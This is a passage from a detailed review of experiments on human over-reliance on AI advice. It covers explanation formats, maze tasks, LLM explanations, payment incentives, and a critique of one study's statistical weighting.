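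Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant across the whole group. They were significant among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. That group rated the forcing designs 3.44 for preference and 3.56 for trust, compared with 3.75 and 3.89 for the ordinary ones.

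Yet those participants also gained the most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both choices correct rose from 2% to 11%. Among people with a low need for cognition, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, although clicking takes far less time than waiting 30 seconds. Participants received a flat $2.50, and the top performer in each of three batches won a $3 prize, so most had almost no financial reason to study an explanation.

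### A maze in which checking can be easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed another reason for the disappointing results. They argued that in earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. They expected explanations to reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

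The experiments used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which led out. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people averaged in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path, as a highlighted line through the maze or a written list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

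Participants practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. They then did 30 mazes without this feedback, and the AI's suggestion was wrong on six of them. People with hard mazes did half as many because each took longer. The study measured over-reliance by how often participants agreed with wrong suggestions, which would be 25% of the time if they guessed at random.

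In the first three studies, participants received $4 for 20 minutes and no bonus. They would have earned the same by accepting every suggestion, so any checking they did came from motives other than money. A few said they enjoyed the mazes.

An invented example shows how the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation could affect whether participants solve the maze, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Suppose that being right is worth 10p to a participant. Solving takes effort worth 1p on an easy maze and 5p on a hard one. Checking takes effort worth 0.5p with a highlighted path and 2p with a written explanation. Participants who solve or check always end up right, but the AI is wrong one time in five, and those who find an error by checking must then solve the maze as well.

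| Average value after effort | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the suggestion | 8p | 8p |
| Solve the maze alone | 9p | 5p |
| Check a highlighted path | 9.3p | 8.5p |
| Check a written path | 7.8p | 7p |

On an easy maze, the person should solve or check, and will catch wrong suggestions with or without an explanation. On a hard maze, accepting is best unless there is a highlighted path to check. A written path does not change the choice, although checking it takes less than half the effort of solving the maze. For an explanation to reduce over-reliance, checking it has to be worth more than accepting the suggestion, not just easier than doing the task.

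### Harder mazes and clearer explanations

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw the highlighted path. On hard mazes, the path reduced over-reliance. The estimated difference was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.89 to 2.76. This appears to be a difference in log-odds. If so, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a sixth of what they were without it. A person who would otherwise have accepted 60% of wrong suggestions would accept about 21%.

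The study found no clear difference on easy and medium mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that explanations don't change over-reliance on easy tasks, but the evidence is weak. The interval for easy mazes runs from −1.68 to 2.17, so it includes an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. Over-reliance without an explanation was also far lower on easy mazes than on medium ones, which left little for an explanation to reduce.

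Study 2 compared highlighting the path with writing out the moves. Over-reliance was lower with highlighting, by about 1.63 on the same scale for both medium and hard mazes. That would cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a fifth. Written moves did no better than no explanation.

This is the best evidence in the series that the effort of checking matters, since both formats described the AI's path and differed mainly in how hard it was to follow. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two formats. They recruited 170 new people to read the written paths and compared them with the highlighting group from Study 1.

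Study 3 used explanations meant to make the AI's mistakes impossible to miss. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall. Another 15 saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion (0% over-reliance).

That figure comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw three wrong suggestions. A group this small could accept none of them even if as many as 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong suggestion. The study was also exploratory, with no preregistered hypotheses. The blue line was effectively an alarm, because it appeared only when the AI was wrong. A real system that could detect its own mistakes that reliably could correct them before making a suggestion.

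### What people gave up for an explanation

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied bonuses in Study 4, then used Study 5 to measure how much 76 participants valued an explanation. Each person chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for doing it with an explanation too. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits. If the person accepted, the next offer fell to 25, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the offer approached the amount at which the person found the two options equally attractive.

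Participants gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one. A hundred credits were worth 10 cents, so participants valued the clearer format at about 2 cents a maze.

These amounts match the predicted order, but they do not measure effort alone. Participants earned the credits for correct answers, and an explanation could improve their chance of being right. Someone who would be right 80% of the time with only the suggestion and 95% with an explanation should be willing to give up about 16 credits for the explanation, even if both versions took the same effort.

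### When easier checking reduces over-reliance

The maze results support the idea that people check more when checking is easy, but they do not show that any explanation that is easy to understand will help. A highlighted path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, whereas highlighted words in a review only show what influenced the AI and can make a wrong answer look convincing.

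In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people whether to lend money to applicants. When participants saw only the AI's recommendation, they followed 62.0% of its wrong advice. When they also saw which features most influenced the recommendation, they followed 62.5%. When they instead saw the predicted profit or loss from each option, they followed 70.9%, although the difference could be due to chance. A profit forecast takes seconds to read, but a person with no lending experience cannot check it.

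The time and effort of checking also do not explain why people in the 2021 experiments did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for explanations to help and that the LSAT arguments were too complicated. That could explain why people didn't improve, but not why they did worse. The most likely additional cause is that the explanations made the AI seem more reliable. Under the threshold rule, people who think the AI is more reliable have a reason to accept more of its advice, even if the explanations also make checking easier.

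Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried their idea on another task in two preregistered studies. Participants answered questions about either one or five Wikipedia paragraphs, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early.

The researchers later concluded that the task with five paragraphs had not been hard enough. In the condition with five paragraphs and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers reached it after the studies had failed. A fair test would use new tasks and measure beforehand how much effort it takes to solve them and to check the AI's answers, so that nobody could decide afterwards that a task had been too easy.

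### Explanations that language models write

Researchers still cite the review and maze experiments as support for opposing answers to the question, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Chatbots make the question more pressing because they usually explain their answers without being asked and can argue fluently for a wrong one.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions. The researchers prepared responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity and presented them as coming from an imaginary model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

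Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, much as in the 2021 experiments. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. A source gives people something besides the model's own argument to compare with its answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. People relied less on the answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. That fits the account in which people check more when checking takes less effort, since a reader can spot a contradiction without looking anything up. But only three explanations had contradictions, and these arose naturally, so the questions they came from may have differed from the rest in other ways.

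Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. They showed 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them with the model's reasoning. The students judged correctly whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Each percentage is based on 152 judgements, so the difference is four judgements, which is no real evidence that the reasoning made the students less accurate.

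The reasoning may not have helped because the students could already check most of the answers themselves. AI raters that had to respond immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the reasoning. An explanation may therefore help most when the checker cannot easily solve the problem, which agrees with the maze results. But AI raters do not get bored or save effort as people do.

Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to compare explanations from seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. Explanations from the more accurate models tended to be less useful for judging their answers, mainly because the raters missed more of those models' mistakes.

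Training a model on people's preferences between responses could also make its mistakes harder to catch. For one model, this training lowered raters' success at catching a set of especially difficult mistakes from 71.7% to 60.2%. These were wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had accepted before they saw any reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong reasoning sound more convincing.

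Rewriting the explanations in a different style or adding statements of confidence did not help the raters, but two methods that added new information did. For mathematics, the researchers compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out any inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. As with the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the improvement came from evidence beyond the original explanation.

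### How much time explanations add

Explanations also take time to read, even when people then accept the advice. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues measured this time in *Less or More* (2025), with 44 people using a simulated smartwatch. Participants watched 30-second videos of everyday activities and imagined they were wearing the camera. A language model then recommended an action on the watch, such as opening an app, and participants accepted or dismissed it.

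An explanation in ordinary sentences added about 4.6 seconds to each decision compared with a bare recommendation. (The paper's text gives no unit for this estimate, but seconds fit the task.) A shorter version, which listed only the person's goal, activity, location and an object they were using, added about 1.9 seconds. Showing the short version automatically only when the AI's confidence was low, and at the press of a button otherwise, added 2.7 seconds. Many participants disliked having to press the button.

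Both explanations increased trust, but only the short one raised acceptance, by about 7 percentage points when it was always displayed. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted more good recommendations or more bad ones, so the result does not show whether over-reliance changed.

In the earlier invented example with a 300-second limit, a person who accepted every recommendation, at 3 seconds each, got 65 of 100 cases right. If reading an explanation added 1.9 seconds to every case, they would finish only 61. Even if the explanations helped them get all 61 right, they would have four fewer correct answers than before, though they would also avoid the 35 wrong ones.

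With only 30 cases, reading the longer explanation every time would take 228 of the 300 seconds. If that raised accuracy to 85%, the person would average 25.5 correct answers, compared with 24.1 from the earlier mix of solving and accepting.

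## Experiments that vary the pay for right and wrong answers

Under the threshold rule, a higher reward for right answers or a heavier penalty for wrong ones should make people accept advice unchecked less often. But people can also respond to higher stakes without checking, by becoming warier of the AI or, if the rules allow, leaving hard questions unanswered.

### A larger bonus for each right answer

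In their fourth maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the bonus for choosing the right exit. All 114 participants did hard mazes with the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They earned this bonus whether they traced the maze or just accepted the suggestion. Holstein and colleagues, by contrast, propose a bonus for independent answers.

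Over-reliance fell by an estimated 0.93 when the bonus rose from 1 cent to 50 cents (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently in log-odds as in the earlier maze studies. If so, someone who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 37% at 50 cents, or between 26% and 50% across the credible interval. The highlighted path, which made the suggestion easy to check, appears to have had a larger effect, estimated at 2.47, which would cut the same 60% to about 11%.

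The extra money people could earn by solving the mazes themselves helps explain the result. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 16 mazes, so someone who solved every maze correctly would get 4 more right than someone who always accepted the AI's answer. Averaged over all 16 mazes, that is worth a quarter of a cent per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one.

The researchers showed participants both rates because people judge an amount of money against a reference point. Fifty cents may therefore have had more effect when participants could compare it with 1 cent than it would have had alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported only how the bonus affected responses to wrong suggestions. The bonus may also have led people to reject more right suggestions or to work more slowly.

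### A prize, extra work and attitudes to AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants compared each figure with a table from the report and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Everyone received £1.95 for ten tables, and half could also win 75p by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

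The prize had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how often people corrected the AI. It may have been too small, since an average participant could expect 7.5p from it, or 0.75p for each table, and a table took about 55 seconds. Beck and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task may also have mattered. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. More effort would not necessarily have helped them catch errors that depended on the rules.

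The experiment also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the rest only had to click. Participants who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures, as the threshold rule predicts. They also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

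One confusing table may have contributed to this result. The AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it, so anything that discouraged corrections would have improved the score on that table.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical participants were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics.

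But the task favoured sceptics, because the AI's figures were wrong for four of the seven tables that were scored. The researchers left the first three tables out of the scoring because they had made the AI's figures there either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered (they did not). Sceptics also rejected more of the right figures, so they could have lost their advantage with an AI that was right nine times in ten.

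### Bonuses that shrink with each mistake

People tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tried to use this loss aversion to make participants more careful. Online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer.

One group expected a fixed payment, while the other was told that mistakes would reduce a bonus. Each mistake would take 80 cents from a possible $2 on eight "high stakes" reviews, and 10 cents from a possible $1 on eight "low stakes" reviews. In the end, everyone received the same $5 bonus.

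Haduong and Smith kept data from 85 people in their first experiment. On the high-stakes reviews, participants who faced losses corrected more of their wrong first answers after right advice than participants with fixed pay did. The two groups kept their right first answers about equally often after wrong advice. On the low-stakes reviews, participants who faced losses gave up more of their right first answers after wrong advice than those with fixed pay did. Haduong and Smith concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high.

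The evidence for this is weak. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and on high-stakes reviews, and 49% on low-stakes ones. The differences in reliance were also tiny, with effect sizes of about 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1. A sample of 85 people could not reliably detect effects that small, so the statistical tests probably treated judgements from the same person as independent.

In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. The improvement on high-stakes reviews was no longer statistically significant. On low-stakes reviews, people who faced losses again abandoned more correct first answers than those with fixed pay. Accuracy was 49% in both groups.

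Participants had little chance of improving, however much they cared, because they did no better than guessing and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the first experiment, people spent an average of 69 seconds considering the advice on high-stakes reviews and 63 seconds on low-stakes ones, but times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

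The payment rule also made the two levels of stakes less different than they appear. Three mistakes on the high-stakes reviews were enough to lose the whole $2, so a person who guessed on all eight could expect to keep only about 9 cents. Although the penalty for each mistake was eight times as large on the high-stakes reviews, raising their accuracy from 50% to 60% would add about 14 cents there, compared with 8 cents on the low-stakes ones.

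### Penalties when people must accept or reject

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers in a task where 404 participants each predicted whether 40 loan applicants would default. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, which the researchers had calibrated, and either accepted or rejected the prediction. A right answer earned 10 points, worth 2.5 cents. A wrong answer lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other.

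With only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one. If c is the chance that the AI is right and β is the penalty as a multiple of the reward, accepting is worth c − (1 − c)β and rejecting is worth (1 − c) − cβ. The two are equal when c is one half, whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty is therefore no reason in itself to reject more advice, though it gives people more reason to study the application themselves.

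The researchers fitted a range of mathematical models to participants' choices. Models that used only the AI's recommendation and confidence predicted the choices less well than a standard statistical method. The best models also included the person's own judgement, and they matched the standard method. In the one that the researchers used to compare the two groups, the formula for a person's belief in the AI's answer simplifies to:

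log-odds that the AI is right = s × (log-odds from the AI's confidence + log-odds from the person's own judgement)

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%. The number s measures how strongly the person responds to the evidence, and is the product of two parameters that the researchers fitted separately. Suppose the AI is 70% confident and the person has no view either way. The person acts as though the AI has a 70% chance of being right if s is 1, and a 60% chance if s is 0.5.

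For most combinations of human and AI confidence, people facing the heavier penalty acted as though the AI was less likely to be right. They also gave more weight to their own view, so they were more likely to accept advice they agreed with and to reject advice they disagreed with.

This shows that people relied more on their own opinions, which they could do without checking more. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the heavier penalty made people more accurate. They also estimated each participant's own opinion of an application from the answers of 211 other people who had made similar predictions without AI, rather than measuring it directly. A participant who disagreed with the AI after studying an application unusually carefully could therefore appear to have simply trusted the AI less.

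### A trial that changes only the penalty

When people can leave a question unanswered, the penalty also affects whether it is worth answering. In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) of Clemson University registered a trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that could separate these effects. Participants have limited time to count objects in images like those that websites use to tell people from bots. Each right answer earns 25 cents, and the penalty for a wrong one is 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The AI is right two thirds of the time.

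If the penalty for a wrong answer is β cents and an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns an average of 25p − β(1 − p) cents. At the break-even accuracy, p = β/(25 + β), this average is zero, and answering pays the same as not answering. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical participant who counts correctly 80% of the time and would give up 5 cents to avoid counting.

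| Penalty | Break-even accuracy | Average value of accepting the AI's answer | Average value of counting, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cents | 1/3 | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 25 cents | 1/2 | 8.3 cents | 10 cents |
| 37.5 cents | 3/5 | 4.2 cents | 7.5 cents |

The AI's accuracy is above all three break-even points, so accepting its answer is better on average than giving none, whatever the penalty. But the penalty can still affect whether a participant should count. The participant in the table has no reason to prefer counting at the lowest penalty, but should count at the other two.

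Participants click once to reveal the AI's answer and again to copy it as their own, so the researchers can distinguish looking at the advice from accepting it. Participants also estimate how accurate the AI is. If they accept the AI's answer less often when the penalty for a wrong answer is heavier, these estimates could help show whether they think the AI is less accurate or are less willing to risk a mistake.

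Chupak and colleagues planned to recruit 400 people and finish collecting data by October 7, 2026. The registration lists no results. They chose the sample size to detect a change of 1.9 percentage points in accuracy when the AI is available. By the same calculation, the trial can reliably detect a difference in that change between two penalty groups only if the difference is at least about 4.7 points, so it could miss a small effect of the penalty.

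### When people can say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. More advanced models often answered most of them correctly, but the researchers used a weaker one because they wanted advice that people would do better to ignore.

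In the first two studies, nobody gained or lost money by answering. Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in one study and 44% in the other. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%, respectively.

The next three studies added stakes for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only with at least a 50% chance of being right. The table shows the results without stakes and then with them, treating the published averages as shares of all six questions. The last column is the share left after subtracting the other two.

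| Study and condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% | 55% → 46% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | 89% → 81% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% | 40% → 32% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | 87% → 76% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% | 38% → 34% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | 92% → 79% |

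In Study 2, the researchers explained the payment rule once and, after every answer, asked people how confident they were. Stakes did not significantly change how often people declined, but they increased right answers both with and without AI.

In Study 3, the researchers dropped the confidence question and repeated the payment rule with every question. This time, stakes led people in both groups to decline more often, but raised the number of right answers only among those who could ask the AI.

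In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Stakes significantly increased both refusals and right answers when the AI's answer was present, and neither when it was absent. (One sentence in the paper says that incentives improved accuracy when advice was unavailable, but the figures show the reverse.)

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that higher stakes would increase refusals less when people had AI advice. None of the three studies supported this. When stakes had an effect, it was similar in percentage points with and without AI, and it was always much smaller than the effect of the AI.

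Changes in right answers help distinguish caution from better use of advice. When money was at stake in Study 3, people without AI guessed less, declining 9 percentage points more of the questions, but they got no more right. Among people with AI, wrong answers fell by 11 points and right answers rose by about half as much.

They also asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They most likely relied more on their own knowledge, which was better than the AI's. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere. But people without AI could have looked up answers too, and stakes did not make them more accurate in Studies 3 and 4.

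Even with money at stake, people with AI answered far too many questions instead of declining them. Under the payment rule in Study 3, they would lose an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

The confidence ratings from Study 2 may explain this. With money at stake, people who could ask the AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without AI. Under these rules, someone who believes an answer has a 74% chance of being right should give it. A larger penalty might not have stopped them, since they would still expect to gain unless the penalty was nearly three times the reward.

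The AI in these studies was almost always wrong, so any fall in reliance looks like an improvement. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a chatbot that was right on some reasoning problems and wrong on others. The problems were adapted from a test of whether people question their first intuition. In the third experiment, participants received incentives for each item and learned whether they had been right. Access to the chatbot still made them less accurate when it was wrong, and increased the gains from incentives when it was right. Because the incentives and feedback were introduced together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of money.

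### More checking or more caution

People who check advice should reject more of it when it is wrong and still accept it when it is right, while people who have only become warier will reject more of both. The maze study reported results only for wrong suggestions, but checking is the most likely reason that over-reliance fell. A person who rejected the AI's exit without tracing the maze would have had to guess among the other three exits, and would have been right only about 8% of the time.

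With the larger maze bonus, an extra right answer was also worth some effort, and people who made the effort could find it. By contrast, the prize in Beck and colleagues' experiment offered very little for each table. In the hotel review task, people had no reliable way to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, so a bigger potential loss could make them worry more without making them more accurate.

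When people cannot find the answer and may decline to give one, a penalty for wrong answers mainly gives them a reason to decline. This can be useful if someone better informed can take over the case, but it does not increase the number of correct answers. In Study 3 of the film experiments, stakes reduced the number of questions that people without AI answered from 68 to 59 out of every 100. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose from about 41% to 46%, but they got 27 of every 100 questions right instead of 28.

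## An experiment that paid people extra for answering without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposed bonus for independent answers on the task with noisy photographs, in which people have five minutes to accept the AI's labels or choose their own.

### Three ways to divide the same pay

The researchers recruited 180 people in the United States online and randomly assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Everyone received a fixed £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more for right answers, while wrong answers earned nothing.

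| Scheme | Accepting a right label | Choosing to solve and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 6p | 6p |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or higher | 3p | 3p |

Holstein and colleagues call the flat bonus "static" and the targeted one "dynamic". The targeted scheme offered its bonus on the 15 of 30 photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

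Both bonus schemes halved the reward for accepting a correct label to keep the maximum pay equal, so the experiment tests a bonus and a pay cut together. An employer who kept that reward at 6p and added 3p for answering without the AI might get a different result.

Holstein and colleagues chose 30 photographs using labels that six people had given each one for an earlier dataset. People and the AI do equally well or badly on ten of them, the AI got another ten right that people found hard, and it got the last ten wrong though people found them easier. The AI was right on 15 of the 30, compared with 67.5% of a broader test set. A real workload may contain far fewer cases in which a person can correct the AI, so a bonus for answering without it could do less good.

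### Acceptance, accuracy and speed

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, but accuracy hardly changed.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, as a share of photographs completed | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.35 | 26.93 | 23.63 |

People in the targeted scheme accepted 10.1% of the AI's labels when a bonus was available for solving and 45.2% when it was not.

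The next table divides the results by type of photograph.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, people and AI equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Accepted, AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted, people better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Right, people and AI equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Right, AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right, people better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

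Holstein and colleagues emphasise the ten photographs on which people do better than the AI. The targeted bonus raised accuracy on these from 49.9% to 57.3%. The AI was wrong on all ten, so accepting its label was always a mistake.

Dividing the share of these photographs that people got right by the share they chose to solve gives a rough success rate for solving. It is about 64% with standard pay, 57% with the flat bonus and 66% with the targeted one. The targeted bonus apparently led people to try more often, but their success rate hardly rose. With the flat bonus, they also tried more often, but their success rate was lower and their overall accuracy on these photographs fell slightly.

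### How secure the accuracy results are

Holstein and colleagues report that both differences in overall accuracy are statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is surprising for differences of about one percentage point between groups of 60 people.

They also report each difference as a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants vary. The flat bonus lowered accuracy by a d of 0.10, and the targeted bonus raised it by 0.09. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula that links d to t, the statistic used to test a difference between two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂:

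d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 60 people in each group, the square root is 0.183, so a d of 0.10 gives a t of about 0.55. Statistical significance usually requires a t of at least about 2. The table applies the formula to other published effect sizes, all measured against standard pay.

| Comparison | Reported t | t with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, flat bonus | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 5.0 | 0.5 |
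| Accuracy where people are better, targeted bonus | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Acceptance, flat bonus | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −97.1 | −7.3 |

The researchers would have needed about 7,000 people in each group to get a t of 6 from a d of 0.10. Each group had 60 people, who together labelled only about 1,500 photographs.

The most likely cause is how the researchers weighted participants. Someone who completes more photographs gives a more precise estimate, so they gave that person more weight. As Holstein and colleagues explain in their appendix, the weight was

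w = n/(p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of photographs the person completed and p is the share they accepted. For accuracy, p is the share they got right. A person who completes 25 photographs and gets 64% right has a weight of about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, which is close to the 7,000 people that the reported t implies.

A program that treats these weights as numbers of people would therefore calculate as though the experiment had thousands of participants. The weighted t-test in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, assumes that the weights add up to the sample size. Holstein and colleagues do not name their software, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the numbers well. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error, in which researchers count observations instead of the people they tested.

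With the ordinary formula, the gain from 49.9% to 57.3% is no longer statistically significant. The 95% range runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. The fall in acceptance is large enough to remain significant under both schemes.

The weighting also distorts the averages, because p(1 − p) is smallest when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose two people each complete 25 photographs, and one accepts a single label while the other accepts half of them. Their simple average is 27%, but the first person has more than six times the weight of the second, so the weighted average is 10%.

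The formula divides by zero for anyone who always or never accepts the AI's recommendations. Holstein and colleagues gave these people 125% of the largest weight in their group, then capped extreme weights. Researchers who combine percentages from separate studies have the same problem, as *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* explains. *Correction for bias in meta‐analysis of little‐replicated studies* explains that weighting by the number of observations would remove the bias that arises from small studies, though it ignores differences in how much results vary within studies. Here, that would mean weighting each person by the number of photographs they completed.

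The published figures show signs of this distortion. The overall acceptance rate with the flat bonus is 13.0%, lower than the rate for any of the three types of photograph, which is impossible for an ordinary average. The simple average of the three types gives acceptance rates of 48% with standard pay, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus, and accuracy of 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1% respectively. On these averages, the targeted bonus looks better for accuracy and less effective at reducing acceptance. But they still depend on weighted figures, so settling this would require a new analysis of the original data.

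Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort to particular photographs, rather than by making people try harder in general. As evidence, they compare the targeted scheme with standard pay on the same photographs. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.7% on photographs with a bonus and from 78.6% to 79.6% on those without, but only the first gain was statistically significant. The two gains are almost the same size, and the researchers did not test whether they differed. The fall in acceptance on photographs with a bonus is much better evidence that people responded to where the bonus was.

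The results for speed do not depend on the weights. The number of photographs completed differed significantly among the three groups (p = 0.023), but only the flat-bonus and targeted-bonus groups clearly differed from each other. People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort than those with standard pay. Holstein and colleagues estimate that the extra effort accounts for about 26% of the fall in photographs completed, but the interval runs from −154% to 225%, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

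### Choosing "solve" and copying the AI

People could collect the bonus without solving anything. They only had to remember the AI's one-word label, choose "solve" and pick the same label on the next screen.

With the flat bonus, the most profitable of the simple strategies was to choose "solve" for every photograph and copy the AI's label. Someone who did this would get 15 right at 6p each, or 90p, provided that they took no more than ten seconds per photograph. Under the assumptions that Holstein and colleagues used to set the bonus, a person would earn 45p either by accepting every label or by solving photographs themselves until time ran out.

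Many participants seem to have noticed that they could choose "solve" to earn the bonus and still give the AI's answer. They did this at a rate of 17.3% with standard pay, 45.4% with the flat bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. In written comments, participants said they chose "solve" for the money.

Some of these answers reflected honest agreement with the AI. One participant described taking the bonus when they were fairly sure of the answer "and the AI backed it up". That person had made a judgement, and might have pressed "accept" on the same basis under standard pay.

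The ten photographs on which the AI was better show how much this affected the results. The AI was right on all of them, so anyone who solved one correctly gave the AI's answer. When people chose to solve these photographs, they were right about 30% of the time with standard pay, 77% with the flat bonus and 73% with the targeted bonus. These rates are rough calculations from the published averages. People offered a bonus probably copied the AI or chose "solve" because they already agreed with it, since they are unlikely to have become that much better at recognising difficult photographs.

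For the same reason, the lower acceptance on these photographs is not under-reliance, although Holstein and colleagues call it that. With the targeted bonus, people pressed "accept" less often but gave the right answer more often, so they used the AI's correct label more. They rejected about 13% of these correct labels, compared with 19% under standard pay.

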